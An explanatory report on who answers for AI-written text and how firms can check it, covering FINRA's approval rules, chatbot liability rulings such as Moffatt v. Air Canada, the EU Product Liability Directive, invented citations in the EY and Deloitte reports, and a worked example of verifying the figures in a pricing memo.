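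In July 2026, FINRA proposed dropping the general requirement for advance approval. Each firm would instead write procedures stating which kinds of retail communication still need it. The firm would consider eight factors, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, any performance data, and past problems. The content standards would stay the same, and firms could still choose to approve everything. Comments closed on 11 September, and the existing requirement applies unless the SEC approves a change.

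The proposal resembles Anthropic's approach to code, in which the number of human approvals depends on risk. It could also change what a person signs. FINRA suggests that, for AI-written text, firms might consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the AI tool. Gupta, who works on model risk in finance, goes further in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, arguing that the real question is whether a firm can show that it controls the system. His argument is persuasive for chatbots, but a fund advertisement is a single text that thousands of people may read, and a principal can check it in a few minutes.

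FINRA's notice also includes figures on how much advance approval misses. A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it, so each of the filings below had already passed that check. They cover compulsory filings from 2023 to 2025:

| Filings | Number | Not fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Filed before first use by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
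| Other filings before first use (calculated from the rows above) | 3,206 | About 6% |

About 17,000 communications therefore reached the public with a principal's approval and still broke the rule. That is a lot, but it includes technical violations, which FINRA doesn't separate from substantive ones. The figures also leave out errors that principals corrected before filing, so they can't show how much approval improved the copy.

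New firms account for most of the 24%. They must file everything they distribute widely, while other firms mainly file material on particular products, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, a rate of 69% suggests that a named approver is a weak safeguard when the firm has little experience with the standards.

### Should other companies copy the rule?

The main argument against copying the rule is the time it takes to read everything, which delays harmless copy as well as risky copy. In *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins points to how much content sales staff and outside parties can now create compared with the number of people who review advertising. He supports a risk-based approach but wants clearer guidance on how to document it. In *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, also favours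 directing reviewers to where they can protect investors most.

Approval can also become routine. A principal who has approved 200 fund fact sheets that differ only in their figures will probably skim the next one. FINRA doesn't require firms to refile a fact sheet if they have only updated the statistics in a previously filed template. The principal still has to approve it, but she may be the last person to check the new numbers.

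Most other companies also have no regulator that reads their advertisements and sends comments. A principal knows that FINRA staff may review what she approved, which gives her a reason to read it carefully. A company that adopts only the sign-off requirement would lack that incentive, though it could partly make up for this by having someone from another department check a sample of approved copy each month.

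The best argument for the rule is that one approval can protect many readers. If the bookkeeping company emails 5,000 customers about the £24 price, avoiding 5,000 false promises of a refund easily justifies 20 minutes of an approver's time. The same 20 minutes would be hard to justify for a reply to one customer. The limit of 25 recipients separates these cases crudely, but staff can apply it without much argument.

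The company could borrow that threshold and require advance approval for any message to more than 25 customers that mentions a price, a refund or a comparison with a competitor. The approver should know the subject, so someone who handles refunds should approve the refund promise, even if the head of marketing owns the email. The company should record the approved version, the approver's name, the date and a source for every figure, including those in ordinary sentences. General consumer law would still determine what the company owes customers if the email is wrong.

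## Air Canada, UK consumer law and EU product liability: who answers to the customer

Brokerage firms must record which principal approved an advertisement, but most other companies have no such duty. A customer misled by AI-written text rarely knows who approved it, and doesn't need to, because the claim is normally against the company. The best-known example is a dispute over less than $900 involving an airline's chatbot.

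### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes part of the chatbot's answer, according to which people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

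The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after the journey. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets at full price, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused the refund, so Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which decides small disputes in British Columbia.

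Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". That was his interpretation of the airline's position, although National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* presents it as the airline's own argument. Rivers rejected the position because the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

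Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and so had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers asked why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another, and the airline had no answer.

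Air Canada also provided very little evidence. It did not describe how the chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it relied on. It gave no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight. A dated record showing that someone had checked the chatbot's answers against the fare policy would have been relevant to whether the airline took reasonable care. But it might not have helped much, because a careful reviewer should have noticed that this answer contradicted the page it linked to.

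Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Rivers signed the decision with what appear to be two arithmetic errors, which together make the damages $20 too low. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, for a total of $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36. It also gives the reduced cost of the outbound flight as $474.23, but the listed fare, charges and tax add up to $464.23. With both sums corrected, the damages would be $670.88.

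### How much authority the decision has

The tribunal handles claims up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and Business Law Today notes that it is not a court. Judges can adopt Rivers's reasoning but don't have to. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from documents without a hearing. A better-prepared defendant might have argued that a customer who receives a link to the full policy should read it.

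The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, since Rivers applied the same rule to the chatbot as to any other web page. The chatbot may not have used generative AI. Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many chatbots gave scripted answers.

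Two May 2026 rulings from ordinary courts in Germany concern generative AI or chatbots described as AI. Aesthetify GmbH, which offers Botox and laser treatments, had an AI chatbot on its website. When someone asked about the company's two managing directors, who are doctors, the chatbot described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). A consumer association sued to stop the claims.

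On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that a chatbot's answers count as the conduct of the company that deploys it (summarised in Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*). The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes this and the Canadian decision as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. A higher regional court carries far more weight than a small-claims tribunal. However, the judgment was not yet final in June, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

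The court's order is against the company, Aesthetify, according to the judgment text published by the claimant, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, although DLA Piper's subtitle says the court held "doctors liable". The order bans Aesthetify from giving its directors three specialist titles. The association wanted the false statements to stop, so it didn't have to find a patient who had lost money.

On 28 May a regional court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about a search engine's AI-written summaries (LG München I, 2026). It treated the summaries as the operator's own content, so the operator was directly liable for false statements about other companies and could not use the legal protection that search engines have for ordinary results.

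These rulings concern false statements. A customer might also want a company to keep a promise its chatbot made. Suppose the bookkeeping company's chatbot tells a customer that she can keep the £20 price for life. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that she could hold the company to this under "apparent authority", a doctrine that binds a company to an agent's promise if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to think the agent was allowed to make it. Putting a branded chatbot in an official customer-service role arguably does that. None of the three rulings tested the argument, and a court might object that a chatbot can't legally be an agent because it isn't a person.

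### The UK: responsible as if for an employee

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published its advice for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March 2026. Under this advice, a business is as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A company that buys a chatbot should therefore discuss consumer law with the supplier before signing.

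The CMA divides its practical advice into training, monitoring and correction. It uses "training" mostly to mean setting up the agent properly. The business should prompt the agent to respect customers' legal and contractual rights, avoid misleading them by what it says or leaves out, and get any consent the law requires. The business should then test the agent and fix problems before using it with customers. If a supplier does this work, the business should check that it has been done.

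Once the agent is running, the CMA wants "a human in the loop" to check that its decisions are correct. The CMA's examples call for someone "with appropriate experience" to review conversations regularly, so a person probably doesn't have to approve every reply. A company that uses an agent for refunds, for instance, should check whether the agent applies the right time limits and amounts.

The CMA advises businesses to change an AI agent's prompts or workflow quickly when it makes mistakes, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. Air Canada's employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Under the CMA's advice, the airline would have to make that update quickly. A careful company would also search its records for other customers who had received the same answer, although the CMA doesn't mention this.

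Prices in marketing must be accurate and include all unavoidable charges, and any offer or reduction must be genuine. If the new price is £24 plus 20% VAT, an email to consumers should give it as £28.80. An AI-written line such as "normally £30, now £24" would not describe a genuine reduction if the company had never charged £30.

Consumer law protects people who buy mainly for purposes outside their work, so a sole trader who uses the software for business accounts would have to rely on her contract and on other rules against misleading advertising. Writing a less accurate version of the email for business customers would be unwise, and the company may not know which customers are consumers.

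The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the business may also have to compensate customers. For a company with sales of £5 million, the maximum fine would be £500,000, much more than the refunds would cost.

The CMA does not ask for a named approver or for approval before publication, so the company would still need its own rule for approving an email to 5,000 customers before it goes out.

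### The EU: software as a product

Customers in the European Union will have another claim when software injures them or damages their belongings, even if no one was careless. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and expressly defines software as a product. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), this includes AI systems and software that customers use online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

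The manufacturer, meaning whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name after someone else built it, is liable first. The definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, so the bookkeeping company would be the manufacturer of its software even if Claude had written every line. The maker of a defective component is also liable.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, and if there is neither, from the firm that stored and dispatched the product. If nobody can identify any of these parties in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. When several businesses are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

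The directive covers a fairly short list of harms to individuals:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

It also covers financial losses that follow from these, such as lost wages after an injury, but no other financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand to spend or invest on customers' behalf will be liable for harm to people but not for the lost money. The faulty billing code that charges existing customers £24 is outside the directive for the same reason, so those customers would have to use contract or consumer law.

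Suppose instead that an update to the bookkeeping software wipes a customer's laptop. If she uses the laptop for both work and family life, the damage is covered, because the exclusion applies only to property used "exclusively" for professional purposes. Her family photographs are also covered, but her business accounts are not. A file she uses for both purposes probably isn't covered either, because the clause on data omits the word "exclusively".

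### What the injured person must prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. She doesn't have to show how the mistake happened or who made it.

Proving a defect in complicated software is still hard for an outsider, so the directive gives claimants some help. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to do so, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link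 to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Careful review isn't one of the defences listed in the directive. The closest defence is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. That is an objective test of what anybody could have found, so a company can't defend itself by showing that its billing lead read the code twice and missed the fault. The company also usually can't argue that a fault arose after the sale if its own update caused it. It can't exclude its liability through its terms of use either.

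### Where the directive has become law

The new directive applies to products first supplied or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the date as "after 9 December" because the original text did. The old directive covers products supplied before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May. Software that first went on sale in 2025 probably stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it, and a price change is unlikely to count as a substantial modification.

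Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by late summer, and reports no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Slovakia has since followed, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), and Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills.

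The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments. A customer in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't use it directly against a private company and has to rely on the old national law for now. Bulgaria's draft law would deal with this by applying retroactively. Details will also vary by country. Finland, for example, will still deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. In the UK, only Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but a British company that sells software in the EU is subject to it there.

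The European Commission also proposed separate rules on AI liability but withdrew them in early 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring them back (*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### The company pays, and an employee explains

Rivers held Air Canada liable without needing to ask which employee had approved the chatbot's answer. The German orders, the CMA's fines, the Product Liability Directive and the EU duty to label certain AI-written texts are also aimed at businesses. For an ordinary mistake, then, the customer deals with the company. But a freelance developer who sells an app is its manufacturer, and an employee who deliberately deceives customers may be personally liable.

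An internal sign-off rule applies after that. If the bookkeeping company has to honour a false refund promise, the head of marketing answers to its directors as the named owner, but the company can't pass customers' claims on to her.

How far the record of her approval helps the company depends on what the other side has to prove:

| Dispute | Does carelessness matter? | What a record of checking could do |
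|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case | Yes | Help show that the company took reasonable care |
| Order to stop a misleading claim, as in Hamm | No | Very little, if the claim was false |
| CMA investigation | Partly | Show that the company tested the agent, monitored it and corrected it quickly |
| Claim under the Product Liability Directive | No | Help show that the product was safe or did not cause the damage |

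In the first and third rows, the contents of the record matter much more than the signature. "Approved, 3 March" is weak evidence of care, and a note that the head of marketing compared the refund promise with the current policy, kept with copies of both, is much stronger. In a product claim, the approver's name is almost irrelevant, but test results showing that the update could not have deleted the customer's files might decide the case.

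Subject to national law, the directive allows a company that has paid a customer to recover money from a supplier that is liable for the same damage. A record of which version the supplier delivered, and what the company changed afterwards, would help establish which business was responsible for the defect.

The same records can help the claimant. If the billing lead writes "deletion routine not tested, approving for now", a court could order the company to disclose her note. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries even messages to a company's own lawyers aren't protected from disclosure. Writing less down would still be a mistake, because a recorded doubt is most useful before release, when someone can still test the routine, and a company with no records has little evidence to rebut a presumption that its product was defective.

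Companies may need to keep these records for longer than they expect. An injured person has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. By then the approver may have left and the AI model may no longer be available, so the company should store the approved version and the test results with the approver's name.

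## Verified figures: a wrong statistic in a Google advert and an AI-drafted pricing memo

A dated record of a check helps a company only if the check could have found the mistake. People often disagree about what counts as checking a statistic. Google faced this problem with an advert for the February 2025 Super Bowl, in which a Wisconsin cheese shop used Google's AI model, Gemini, to write product copy. The copy included the claim that Gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption".

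### The Gouda figure

A blogger told Google on X that the figure was "unequivocally false" and that Gemini had given no source for it. According to VICE, Jerry Dischler of Google defended the figure by replying that several websites carried it.

He was right about the websites. McGraw Hill's *Google Corrects Its AI Super Bowl Ad Before the Game* (2025) names two, Cheese.com and the site of the Wisconsin Cheese Mart, the shop in the advert. Neither cited an original source for the figure. The shop's owner, McNulty, told Wisconsin Public Radio that Gemini had taken the number from another website, and he asked Google to change the advert. Before the game, Google replaced the figure with a claim that Gouda is "one of the most popular cheeses in the world".

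Ivanova (2025), in *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google's Gemini AI contained a whopper…*, presented the ad's wrong cheese statistic as a reminder that AI makes up facts. Google blamed inaccurate web pages, according to TechRadar's *Google fumbles Gemini Super Bowl ad's cheese statistic*. Google was probably right about the cause, since the figure was already online, but a false claim misleads customers just as much when an AI copies it as when an AI makes it up.

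Dischler had shown where the number appeared, but not that it was true. Websites copy one another, so ten pages with the same figure may all go back to one person's guess. To verify the figure, someone would have to find whoever measured or estimated it and learn how they did so, perhaps from production statistics for each type of cheese. If the search ends at a page with no source, the figure is still unverified, and the writer can delete it. Google could do that without knowing Gouda's true share.

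VICE's writer thought the number seemed high but admitted they would never have thought to double-check it. Most readers probably wouldn't check it either. A company that checks only the numbers that look wrong will therefore miss many errors, including any that look plausible.

### When the citation is false too

Requiring a citation for every number doesn't solve the problem, because AI can invent citations too. In late 2025 the Canadian arm of the consulting firm EY published a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, naming three employees as its authors. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's references and found that many didn't exist. GPTZero sells software that detects invented citations, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. Still, Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) says EY took the report down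 within days, and puts GPTZero's count at 16 invented references out of 27.

The report's summary gave one of the disputed figures, $200 billion, as the value of all loyalty points worldwide and added that customers leave 30–50% of points unused. Six pages later, the report gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If at most half of all points go unused, the total would be at least $400 billion. Anyone comparing the two pages could have noticed the contradiction without looking up a source.

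Each version cited a different source, one an article in Forbes and the other a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. GPTZero could not match the Forbes title to any real article and found that the McKinsey report did not exist. It did find the same McKinsey reference in a blog post from six months earlier, which also gave the $200 billion figure. A conscientious employee checking the figure could have found that post, seen McKinsey in its list of sources and stopped there. To discover the problem, she would have had to try to open the report.

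Sometimes the source is real but doesn't support the sentence. EY's report claimed on one page that attacks on loyalty schemes had risen by 89% since 2019, and on another that they had risen by 89% from 2018 to 2019. GPTZero found a real source that partly confirmed the second version. Tracing a figure therefore includes checking that the draft and the source count the same thing over the same period.

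GPTZero also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated false information from EY's report when asked about loyalty fraud. An employee who asks an AI to check a doubtful figure could get the same figure back, with EY cited as the source.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department published the final report in July 2025. On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review asked about references that a welfare academic believed were false.

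Emails and letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations describe faulty references in the report. It cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed did not exist, one of them on five pages. She had written blog posts with similar titles, which made the references more plausible. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist, although the reference included a volume and page numbers. Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The Associated Press's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

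In a letter of 2 September, later released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI for two "publishing related tasks" after finishing the review: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. An AI that completes a citation has to supply whatever is missing, and it can supply something false, so sign-off rules should cover such tasks even though many managers would consider them clerical.

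Deloitte had trained the team to review all AI output against source materials. It wrote that staff had reviewed this output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) acknowledged in an apology to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if someone read through the citations and corrected details such as punctuation without checking that the books existed.

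Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations disagreed about disclosure. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause of the citation errors to the employment department. The employment department replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but never mentioned AI as the cause. It also noted Deloitte's admission that staff had not followed the firm's policy on telling clients about AI use.

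Deloitte then added a disclosure to the report's methodology, but it covered only the agreed AI tool for analysing code, which nobody had linked to the errors. It did not cover the citation work, which had probably caused the false references.

The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. A spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. The department published the revised report in October 2025 and replaced it with another corrected version the following February, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

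The errors identified in 2025 were in references, a quotation and a summary of a court case. A rule that covered only numbers would have missed all of them, so the rule should also cover quotations, citations and factual claims about named organisations. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report…*, KPMG, another consulting firm, withdrew a report in 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others complained that the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. KPMG could have asked each organisation to confirm the passage about it before publication.

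*Mayor: 'Large chunks' of Deloitte report was written by AI* (Wong, 2026) describes errors in the figures of another Deloitte report, a NZ$435,000 study that concluded that Wellington's council had 330 more staff than it needed. Deloitte had counted some positions twice when it combined current employees with vacant roles, and had relied on three-year-old employment data. The mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI wrote a significant part of the report, but people also make both mistakes without AI.

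The Wellington errors need different checks. Tracing the data to its source would show how old it was, but might not reveal the double counting, because the list of employees and the list of roles could both be genuine. Someone would have to recompute the total from the two lists to see that they overlapped.

### Written rules for checking

Nicole Graham, a risk consultant at the insurance broker Aon, advises US accountants on AI research in *Drafting an AI policy that actually works*, a July 2026 column in the Journal of Accountancy. She recommends that firms require staff to check AI-generated research, technical explanations and citations against primary sources, such as the tax code or official accounting standards, before using them. Staff should also record the prompts, how they verified the output and who reviewed it. The certified public accountant who signs the work is responsible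 for its accuracy and completeness.

This professional advice isn't binding, but Deloitte's team would have found the false references by following it, because they couldn't have opened the two invented books attributed to Crawford. The record of how someone verified the output is probably the most valuable part. A saved prompt shows what a person asked the AI for, but it gives a later reader little evidence of whether the answer was right.

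The column lists drafting internal memos among the uses a firm might treat as lower risk. That makes sense for a memo about office parking, but one that leads the directors to raise prices can do much more damage, even though no customer reads it. A firm should base the level of checking on the decision that depends on the memo.

Primary sources are also of limited help with a forecast, because nobody can look up how many customers will leave after a price rise. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guide to quality assurance for analysis, has a more suitable method for this kind of number. The current edition replaces one from 2015 and adds guidance on AI.

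The book defines four roles:

- the commissioner requests the analysis, sets the requirements and accepts the result
- the analyst designs the work, carries it out and checks it
- the assurer reviews the analyst's checks, does more where necessary and reports errors
- the approver examines the evidence from both and confirms that the work has had enough checking.

A team can fill a role, but one individual must be accountable for it. For quick or simple work, one person can hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

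As in code review, the person who prompted the AI shouldn't count as an independent checker. The company should treat her as the analyst and ask someone else to be the assurer.

The Government Analysis Function also recommends an assumptions log. For each assumption, the log should record how reliable it is, how it affects the result, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. A forecast of customer losses belongs in the log. An analyst who can't explain why the AI chose a number will have trouble filling in the entry, and it is useful to find that out before the directors vote.

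The amount of checking should depend on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. When there isn't enough time for this checking, the analyst should say so in an assurance statement, a short account of the checks and the known limitations. Outside contractors' work has to meet the same requirements, and the department that commissioned it remains accountable for ensuring that it does. Under this rule, a British department in the position of Deloitte's client would have had to ask how the firm checked its report.

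The book doesn't include figures on how many errors the four roles catch, but it describes one training exercise that other organisations could copy. The UK's energy department runs sessions in which staff practise on a deliberately sabotaged model.

Both the accountancy column and the AQuA Book can be adapted fairly easily into a company rule on AI-drafted pricing memos, though neither is one itself.

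### A pricing memo with one doubtful number

Suppose a software company has 10,000 customers who each pay $40 a month. Serving a customer costs $22 a month, so the company's monthly margin is

10,000 × ($40 − $22) = $180,000.

A product manager asks an AI to draft a memo on raising the price to $46. The AI predicts that 4% of customers will leave. That would leave 9,600, and the new margin would be

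9,600 × ($46 − $22) = $230,400.

The memo recommends the rise because it would add $50,400 a month. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the 4% figure, and the AI hasn't given any evidence for it.

At the new price, the company earns a margin of $24 per customer. It needs 7,500 customers ($180,000 ÷ $24) to earn what it earns now, so it gains from the price rise only if fewer than 25% of its customers leave.

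| Customers who leave | Customers who stay | Monthly margin | Change from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9,600 | $230,400 | +$50,400 |
| 10% | 9,000 | $216,000 | +$36,000 |
| 25% | 7,500 | $180,000 | None |
| 30% | 7,000 | $168,000 | −$12,000 |

The other inputs matter less to the decision. If the company had 9,000 customers instead of 10,000, the gain would shrink to $45,360, but the price rise would still break even at a 25% loss rate. If serving a customer cost $26 instead of $22, both margins would be much lower, but the gain would only go from $50,400 to $52,000. The company can also look up its customer numbers and costs in an afternoon. The loss rate is the least certain number in the memo and the most likely to reverse the recommendation, so someone should check it first.

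The check doesn't have to be precise. The company could lose six times as many customers as predicted and the price rise would still just about pay, so the checker mainly needs to find out whether a 25% loss is realistic. She could start with what happened after the company's last price rise. If there wasn't one, the company could charge 500 randomly chosen customers $46 and compare them with customers who still pay $40. If 20 of the 500 left because of the price, the true rate would probably be between about 2.5% and 6%. That is well below 25%, although a short test would miss customers who wait a few months before leaving.

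She should also ask whether the 4% is a single loss, as in the memo, or a monthly rate, which is how software companies often measure departures. If the higher price drove away 4% of the remaining customers every month, and no new ones replaced them, about 7,200 would be left after eight months. The monthly margin would then be about $173,000, less than the company earns now.

The $22 cost per customer needs a similar check. Suppose $10 of it is each customer's share of the office rent, which the company must pay even if customers leave. Losing a customer then saves only $12, and the price rise stops being profitable when about 18% of customers leave, instead of 25%. In the Government Analysis Function's terms, checking whether the analysis suits its purpose is validation, and checking whether it meets its specification is verification. The memo could pass verification and still use the wrong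 kind of cost, which is a validation problem.

### The table of verified figures

The finished memo could include this table:

| Figure | Source | Checker | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 customers | Billing system, paid accounts on 1 March | R. Sato, billing | 2 March | Traced |
| $40 current price | Price list in force on 1 March | R. Sato, billing | 2 March | Traced |
| $46 proposed price | Pricing director's request of 24 February | H. Lloyd, finance | 3 March | Traced |
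| $22 unit cost | February accounts: $220,000 of hosting, support and payment fees ÷ 10,000 | H. Lloyd, finance | 3 March | Recomputed |
| $180,000 current margin | 10,000 × ($40 − $22) | H. Lloyd, finance | 3 March | Recomputed |
| 4% of customers leave | AI prediction, no supporting data | None | None | Unverified |
| $230,400 new margin | 9,600 × ($46 − $22) | H. Lloyd, finance | 3 March | Unverified |
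| 25% break-even loss | 1 − $180,000 ÷ (10,000 × $24) | H. Lloyd, finance | 3 March | Recomputed |

Lloyd recomputed the new margin and found no mistake, but still marked the figure unverified because it depends on the predicted 4%. Otherwise anyone could turn a guess into a verified figure by multiplying it by something accurate. The break-even figure doesn't depend on the prediction, so the memo would do better to open with "the rise pays unless more than 25% of customers leave" than with a promise of $50,400 a month.

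The source for the $22 unit cost lists its components, so a director can see that it covers hosting, support and payment fees but not office rent. The director can then ask whether support costs would fall if customers left.

The table lets the product manager show that the 4% is still a guess. Automation bias makes this more important, since directors may trust the AI's 4% as readily as the accurate numbers around it. Many companies would instead put "all figures checked" at the end of the memo. The directors then wouldn't know who had checked the figures, or whether that person had consulted the billing system or only reread the draft. In this case the statement would also be false, because the 4% hasn't been checked, but a less careful manager might use it anyway after checking the other seven figures.

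The table covers only the figures someone thought to include, so it wouldn't show that the memo ignores customers who switch to a cheaper plan. An AI could also fill in every row, including the names and dates, so the people named should enter their own checks and attach the evidence, such as the export from the billing system. The approver can then pick a row and repeat the check, which would take a few minutes for the customer count.

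A long memo might contain 60 numbers. A table of all of them would take hours to prepare, and few directors would read it. The company could require full entries for the figures that affect the decision and leave out most of the others. Unlike FINRA's record-keeping rule, the company's rule should cover statistics in sentences as well as in charts and tables, since the AI's 4% would probably appear in a sentence. It should also require a row for any quotation or outside claim that supports the recommendation, such as a competitor's price or a line from a customer survey.

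The directors can still make a decision when a row is unverified. They could approve the $46 price for 500 customers, name someone to measure how many leave, and wait for that result before raising the price for the other 9,500.
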